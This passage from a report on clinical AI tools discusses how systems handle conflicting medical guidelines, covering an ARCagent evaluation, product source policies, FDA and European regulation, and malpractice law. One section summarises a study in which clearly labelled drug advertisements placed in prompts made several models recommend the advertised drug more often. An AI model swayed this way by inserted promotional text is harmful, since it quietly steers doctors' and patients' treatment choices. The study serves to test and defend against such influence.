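| Grok-4.20 alone | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 90.2 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| ARCagent with ordinary retrieval | 89.3 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| ARCagent in full | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |

ARCagent runs on Grok-4.20, so the important comparison is between the first and last rows. The AI judge scored the full system about four points higher than the base model overall and five points higher on conflict questions. The human raters scored it half a point lower, which is effectively no difference on 50 pairs. Only the AI judge's scores therefore support Chen's headline claim that ARCagent outperforms every base model.

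The comparison with ordinary retrieval is more favourable to ARCagent. Adding a library and a plain search made Grok-4.20 worse according to both the AI judge and the humans, and the conflict adjustment and topic boosts recovered the loss. That is a good reason to use a registry in a system that already needs a library, for example to cite its sources, but a weak reason to build a library to handle conflicts.

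The scoring method may also explain part of the AI judge's result. Answers are scored on whether they cover a list of expected points, and on a conflict question those points presumably include both sides. A system instructed to mention both sides will cover them more often, whether or not it describes each side correctly.

One of Chen's examples shows the difference. Asked whether GET is still recommended, Grok-4.20 alone answered that it isn't and cited NICE's and the CDC's advice against it. (Chen writes that the base model didn't mention NICE's position, but the printed answer does.) ARCagent gave the same answer but then flagged a conflict, because IQWiG had reported a short-term benefit from structured activity in some patients.

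IQWiG's final report doesn't support that, because the institute had withdrawn its tentative finding in favour of GET. ARCagent's answer therefore exaggerates the disagreement and might lead a patient to think a German institute backs the therapy. The registry's most serious entry concerns CBT, on which the two bodies nearly agree.

In another example, a patient has been ill for five months and has no cognitive symptoms. ARCagent wrongly tells the doctor that the 2015 American criteria require cognitive impairment. The criteria accept either cognitive impairment or orthostatic intolerance (symptoms that get worse on standing up). A doctor who relied on ARCagent's answer could rule out the illness for the wrong reason.

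These mistakes come from entering conflicts by hand. A person reads two long documents, decides what each one recommends and writes down a direction. The system then repeats any misreading to every user, with citations. Registry entries need at least as much checking as the guidelines themselves, preferably by someone from each issuing body's country, and again whenever either document changes.

The work also grows quickly. ARCagent has four conflicts for one illness, while Bergamaschi and colleagues' program found 731 differences between two editions of one reference. Nobody will enter all of those by hand, but a similar program could draft the entries, and clinicians could check the ones that affect treatment.

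Holding conflict passages back unless a trigger fires is reasonable, because few people who ask about sleep want to read about the exercise dispute. Chen reports no false alarms on questions such as the best way to pace activities, but gives no figure for questions that should set off a trigger and don't. Someone might write that a physiotherapist wants them to walk a little further every day, without using any of the listed phrases. The penalty would then lower the ranking of NICE's own passages on GET, which contain its warning. Other sources in the library also advise caution, so the answer might still be safe, but a safety warning should never be ranked lower for being controversial.

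### An ordered procedure

The blood pressure rules mostly fail because a system applies one of them to everything. Several work well as steps in the right order. The order below combines steps that different research groups have used separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Remove superseded versions.** Drop any recommendation that its own issuer has replaced or withdrawn, or that a court has suspended, as with the CDC's January memo on vaccines. This has to happen for each recommendation, because a current document can quote an old rule. Old versions belong in a separate archive for questions about the past.

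2. **Check that each recommendation applies.** Compare its country, population and setting with the patient's, and ask the user for a missing fact only if it could change the outcome. For the man in Leeds this leaves NICE as the local guideline, with the others as background.

3. **Confirm that the conflict is real.** Yaacoub and colleagues' method is to compare the population, the treatment and the alternative one by one. The word "hypertension" would fail such a check, since it starts at 130/80 in America and 140/90 in England. Two guidelines that both recommend "treating hypertension" may disagree about this man, and two that define it differently may agree about a man at 142/92.

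4. **Find the cause.** A disagreement about facts calls for a look at the dates of the evidence searches and the quality of the trials. One about circumstances usually points to the local guideline, and one about values belongs to the patient. The blood pressure conflict contains some of each, but for a man with a small likely benefit and a small burden it is mostly about values.

5. **Put safety warnings first.** If any credible guideline warns of serious harm, the answer should open with the warning, even if other guidelines don't share it.

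6. **Answer, or show the choice.** If one recommendation clearly applies, give it and mention any disagreement briefly. If the decision turns on values, set out the options with their likely effects.

Emergencies are an exception to the order. A man with blood pressure above 180/120 and chest pain needs urgent care, and the system should tell him so before it compares guidelines.

The fifth step matters even for this man's lifestyle advice, because the guidelines disagree about potassium. The American guideline supports potassium-based salt substitutes and recommends moderate potassium supplementation, ideally from food. NICE tells doctors not to offer potassium supplements for blood pressure.

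Both warn that extra potassium can be dangerous for some people, but their lists differ. The American exceptions are people with kidney disease and those on drugs that make the body retain potassium. NICE's warning about salt substitutes also includes older people, people with diabetes and pregnant women. A cautious system would give the longer list. It would also take into account that two of the main types of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, are on both lists. If the man in Ohio starts one of them and buys a salt substitute because the same guideline recommends it, the combination could harm him, even though each piece of advice is good on its own.

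Giving the longest list, with every warning from every country, makes the important ones easy to miss. Limiting the step to serious harms keeps the list manageable, though someone has to decide which harms are serious.

A longer procedure also has more steps that can go wrong. If each of the six steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all six would be right in only about 74% of cases. Ordinary software should therefore do as much of the work as possible, since it can check dates, countries and numerical thresholds exactly if the records are good. The language model is better used for reading the question, explaining why the guidelines conflict and writing the answer. Finding the cause of a conflict is the hardest step to automate, but it can be done in advance if registry entries record why two bodies differ as well as which way each one leans.

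### Answering a patient and answering a clinician

ARCagent writes in two modes. Patients get plain language and cautious wording, and the system does not give them specific drug doses or a precise prognosis. Clinicians get technical terms, guideline versions and other diagnoses to consider. In both modes, ARCagent must cite sources and attribute each side of a registered conflict.

Whether an answer acknowledges a disagreement shouldn't depend on who is asking, but how much of it the answer explains can. Chen gives the example of asking why some doctors write ME and others CFS, once in clinician mode and once in patient mode. The clinician gets the history of the names, while the patient is told simply that both refer to the same illness. That simplification is fine because nothing the patient does next depends on the history. The dispute over exercise therapy shouldn't be left out, though,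 because a patient may have to decide whether to join a programme.

A useful answer for the man in Ohio would begin with the recommendation that applies to him. The current American guideline advises a blood pressure drug now, along with lifestyle changes, if his average really is 134/84 and his 8.4% risk comes from the PREVENT calculator. The answer would then explain that guidelines elsewhere would usually start with lifestyle changes alone, and that the drug might prevent a heart attack, stroke or similar event in about eight of every 1,000 men like him over ten years. It would end by suggesting that he bring his doctor several readings from different days, a list of his medicines, and his own view on taking a daily pill.

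If he lived in Leeds, the answer would start with the NICE guideline. It would tell him that he doesn't have high blood pressure by the standard his doctor uses, that NICE recommends healthy-living advice, and that he should have it measured again well before five years are up. One sentence on the American guideline is enough to keep him from being alarmed if he finds it himself. Leaving it out would make the answer simpler, but it would seem ignorant or evasive as soon as he searched the web.

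His doctor needs the details behind these sentences: the exact thresholds, the class and level of each American recommendation (including the weaker evidence on diastolic pressure), the date of each evidence search, and the name of the calculator used for each percentage. The doctor also needs the facts that would change the advice, such as a diagnosis of diabetes or a home average of 135/85.

More detail also gives clinicians a chance to catch mistakes. In Google's study, an AI system advised starting thyroid hormone before the blood tests were back. The doctor refused but accepted its suggestion of an additional blood test, and ended with a better plan than either had produced alone. If the system had given only its conclusion, the doctor would have had a harder time separating the good advice from the bad.

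A system often can't tell who is asking, since a patient can claim to be a nurse and a nurse may be asking about her own father. It is safer to adapt the vocabulary and amount of detail to the stated role, but give everyone the same recommendation, warnings and account of where guidelines disagree.

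## Who is responsible for the choice of guideline

The answers for the men in Ohio and Leeds depend on a system that holds both American and British guidelines and puts the right one first. Somebody has to arrange that before either man asks anything. The developer decides which documents go into the library and how the search ranks them. A hospital that installs the system may add its own protocols or put certain sources first. The clinician may be able to pick a country, or at least name one in the question. Each of them can easily assume that one of the others has checked that the right guideline comes first.

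### The source policies of three products

OpenEvidence is a free, advertising-funded service for health professionals that searches tens of millions of documents. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains the labels it puts on references. "Highly Relevant" means that the company's search algorithm rated the source as able to answer the question directly, "Top Journal" describes the journal that published it, and "New Research" means that it came out within the past year. No label gives the issuing body, the country or the certainty of the evidence. A doctor in Leeds who asked about blood pressure could therefore see the American guideline correctly labelled "Highly Relevant" and "Top Journal", with no label showing that her colleagues use a different guideline.

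Content agreements also affect what the system can draw on. Besides its deal with NCCN, the company has licensed everything the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* has put out since 1990, according to OpenEvidence (2025). That includes a great deal of advice that later guidelines have replaced.

Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* describes a system that draws only on UpToDate, a point-of-care reference, and lists its assumptions, reasoning and sources with each answer. UpToDate's editors are therefore mainly responsible for the choice of guideline. About 2,500 American hospitals and health systems have adopted the system, and Wolters Kluwer (2026) also reports pilots in 36 countries. iatroX, a British competitor, points out that a question from the UK may also need the UK recommendation or a local pathway. iatroX has a commercial interest in saying so, but Google's results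 with the two editions of BMJ Best Practice support the point.

OpenAI's help page for *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says that ChatGPT "automatically determines which sources to use" from the prompt, and it advises clinicians to review the sources cited in longer research reports. *ChatGPT for Clinicians next cab off the rank*, an article in the Australian medical newspaper The Medical Republic, noted that OpenAI had promised "trusted medical sources" without specifying them.

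| Product | Who chooses the sources | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | The company's search algorithm | References labelled for relevance, journal and newness |
| UpToDate Expert AI | UpToDate's editors | Sources, assumptions and reasoning |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | The software, for each prompt | Cited sources |

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The librarian who wrote UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* could not sign in without a medical licence, and complains that such tools provide answers without showing how they searched. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) argues that researchers and regulators should evaluate the whole configured system instead of the model inside it. That seems right, because GPT-5's benchmark score reveals little about a product that runs on GPT-5 but searches somebody else's library.

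### What American law asks of the software

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be a device. Since 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some software that advises clinicians. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides by two FDA officials, set out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

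1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition and is a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules against every low-risk product.

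The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the agency had added restrictions not in the statute. The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

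The fourth condition matters most for the choice of guideline. In the revised text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and validated it, and anything missing from the patient's record. It also recommends that users be able to identify and obtain the sources, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version".

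One of the agency's worked examples is a program that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It meets the fourth condition because it names the practice guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and flags missing data. The guidelines must also explain how their developers reached the recommendations. A program that ranks depression treatments fails this condition and is therefore a device. One reason it fails is that it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify the ones that best match the patient.

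These are recommendations, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. They mostly cover disclosing the source, not choosing it. For example, a system might show a doctor in Ohio the NICE guideline on blood pressure, with the correct date and a clear explanation of how it applies to her patient. That would appear to meet the fourth condition, even though the advice differs from the American guideline that the patient's cardiologist follows.

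A stricter reading is possible, because the FDA wants recommendations to rest on information that omits nothing material, and an American guideline that advises the opposite is surely material to a doctor in Ohio. But none of the FDA's examples involves conflicting guidelines, so a developer can't be sure whether it has to mention the conflict.

The 2026 revision may even favor developers that include fewer guidelines in their software's library. Software that gives a single specific answer, such as one antibiotic, still fails the third condition. However, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if the software meets the other conditions and only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define. For the man with a reading of 134/84, a library with only the American guideline contains one option, a drug alongside lifestyle changes, while a library with all six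 guidelines contains at least two. The developer that collected fewer guidelines would find it easier to argue that its single answer was the only appropriate one, which can't be what the FDA intended.

The agency is more cautious about urgent decisions. It thinks clinicians with no time to check a recommendation tend to rely on it too much, which is known as automation bias, so software for emergencies fails the fourth condition. But a family doctor with ten minutes per patient doesn't have much time either. The condition concerns whether the software is intended to let doctors check its recommendations, so software may meet it even if a doctor never opens the guideline it cites.

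### Europe and Britain

EU law has no equivalent of the fourth condition. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, whether or not the doctor can check its reasoning. An independent organisation must assess software in these classes before sale. A program that only searches a library and returns documents usually isn't a medical device, so a system's legal status depends largely on whether it applies the guideline to a patient.

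Britain still uses rules based on older EU law, which put much of this software in class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker declares that its product complies and registers it with the regulator. iatroX's *Using ChatGPT clinical decision support UK safety guide 2026* describes the company's own tool as a registered class I device that retrieves NICE guidelines and answers general clinical questions. Registration doesn't mean that the regulator has examined the answers or the choice of guidelines. In the United States, a similar tool might avoid device regulation.

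### Guidelines as evidence in court

If a patient sues, the court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. Expert witnesses usually describe that standard, and guidelines can support or undermine their testimony. A guideline seldom decides a malpractice case by itself, though some documents, such as the Chinese treatment norms, carry more weight.

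In *Hinlicky v. Dreyfuss*, for example, a woman had a heart attack and died after surgery to clear an artery in her neck, and her family argued that the doctors should have tested her heart beforehand. The anaesthetist showed the jury a flowchart from the American heart societies' guideline, which he had used to decide that she didn't need the tests. The jury found for the doctors. In 2006 New York's highest court upheld the judge's decision to admit the flowchart, because its purpose was to illustrate the anaesthetist's reasoning, not to prove that the guideline was right.

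A doctor who uses an AI system could offer similar evidence only if she had done the reasoning herself. The anaesthetist could explain which branch of the chart his patient belonged on. A doctor who says only that the system recommended a treatment has not explained the choice, and the software's list of sources helps only if she looked at them.

English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test, from 1957). Since 1997 they have also required that opinion to withstand logical scrutiny. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that judges must not simply equate guidelines with the medical standard. In both countries, a doctor can depart from a guideline without being negligent, and can be negligent for following one that did not suit the patient.

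Suppose a doctor in Leeds prescribes a drug for the man with a reading of 134/84 because her AI system answered from the American guideline, and he faints and breaks a hip. The guideline is respectable evidence that the treatment is reasonable. She would still need experts to testify that responsible doctors would prescribe it for a patient like him, and the other side would point out that by NICE's definition he didn't have high blood pressure. If she hadn't noticed that the guideline was American, her defence would be much weaker.

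If she follows NICE and doesn't mention the American recommendation, she is probably safe legally. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments, but that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. Although the law doesn't require it, she could still mention the American guideline because it is useful to the patient.

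In the opposite case, a doctor in Ohio follows an answer based on NICE and recommends only lifestyle changes, and the man then has a stroke. His lawyers would cite the American guideline, and the doctor would have to explain why she used a British one. A foreign guideline would be even less persuasive in the few states, such as Tennessee, that still judge doctors by the standard of care in their own or a similar community.

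The lawsuit could still fail, because the patient normally has to show that the mistake probably caused the harm. By the earlier estimate, the drug would prevent about eight of the 84 events expected among 1,000 such men, so it probably would not have prevented his. Ohio and some other states allow claims for a lost chance of survival or recovery in some circumstances, but England's highest court refused such a claim in 2005. The choice of guideline therefore carries more legal risk when the treatment makes a large difference, as antibiotics do for a severe infection, than when the benefit is small.

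No court appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for relying on a language model's choice of guideline, or whether a hospital is at fault for installing a library with the wrong country's guidelines. Developers' liability is also unclear. HCN's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians with New Healthcare-Focused Capabilities* reports that OpenAI leaves liability and the final decision with the clinician, and OpenEvidence's website has a disclaimer that the service does not provide medical advice. Such terms may limit what a doctor can claim from the company, but the patient never agreed to them. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under it, injured patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

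### An advertisement in the prompt

Text that nobody chose as a source can also influence a model's answer. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested this with drug advertisements, in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and analysed 258,559 responses. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

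The effect varied between companies. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*, reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never recommending the advertised drug to always recommending it. Two models did this with dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug. The study tested the versions available in February 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

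The advertisements mostly shifted the models between appropriate treatments, and did not clearly push them towards unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. This makes the shift hard to detect. An answer that chose the advertised drug from a guideline's list of acceptable ones would get full marks on a test of adherence. Users would have trouble noticing too, because only 29.9% of the written answers in one part of the study mentioned the advertisement. When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation repeated about half of the advertisement's claims.

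This matters because guidelines often leave the choice between similar drugs open. A panel that recommends any of four drugs has judged that the differences are small or depend on the patient, and the advertisement in effect determines which one is chosen. Guideline authors at least have to declare the payments they receive, though some don't.

The experiment doesn't show that any current medical product works this way. The researchers inserted the advertisement into the prompt themselves, asked one question per conversation and did not test specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence describes its advertising and answering systems as "fully unconnected". If that is true, advertisers can't influence its answers in the way Omar and colleagues tested. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, published a month before the experiment, found two studies of commercial influence in consumer health,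 and neither demonstrated systematic steering.

Two concerns remain even if the systems are separate. First, the doctor still sees the advertisement next to the answer. EBSCO, which sells a competing reference, cites medical journal editors' guidance against selling advertisements to appear beside articles on the same product in *Are physicians easy prey?* Second, the model's training text may have included marketing. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient.

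Omar and colleagues advise developers and health systems to test their products with and without promotional content, and to disclose any advertising that reaches the model. A hospital could run these tests itself before signing a contract.

### Whether hospitals should set the order of sources

Some hospitals may want to choose for themselves which guideline the system consults first. iatroX mentions Medwise AI, a product for NHS trusts (the organisations that run English hospitals) that adds each trust's policies and its list of approved drugs.

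There are strong practical reasons for local control. A hospital knows which country's guidance applies to it, which drugs its pharmacy stocks and what antibiotic resistance is like in its area, which national guidelines often tell doctors to check. It employs the people who will act on the AI's answers and usually has to pay when they are negligent. Local control should also work technically, since the Gemini models in Google's study largely followed whichever guideline edition they received.

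The main argument against having a model follow local protocols is that it will follow a bad one as readily as a good one. A few busy staff often write a hospital's protocols without doing their own systematic review or using outside reviewers. Many local protocols restate a national guideline, so their advice is not necessarily worse, but an old one can stay in use for years because nobody is responsible for withdrawing it.

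Hospitals also have a financial interest in which guideline they choose. A hospital that earns money from a procedure might rank a specialty society's favourable guideline above a more cautious national one, while a hospital short of money might do the reverse. Either could do so without being dishonest, and patients reading the AI's answer would not see the ranking.

A reasonable compromise is to let hospitals decide how staff deliver care but not who should get it. The same test separates a provincial adaptation from a departure. A hospital could put its protocol first when choosing among the antibiotics a national guideline allows, setting doses its pharmacy can supply, and deciding whom to call at night. If its protocol changed the threshold for treatment, the system would show the national recommendation beside it and label the difference as the hospital's own position. Every protocol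 would need a date, a named owner and an expiry date, after which it would automatically rank below the national guideline.

The hospital would still not control everything its staff read. In The Medical Republic's report, one commentator expects tools like ChatGPT for Clinicians to add to "shadow IT", meaning software that staff use without their employer's approval. Even after a hospital has spent months organizing its sources, a junior doctor may look up a dose on her phone in a product whose sources the hospital did not choose.
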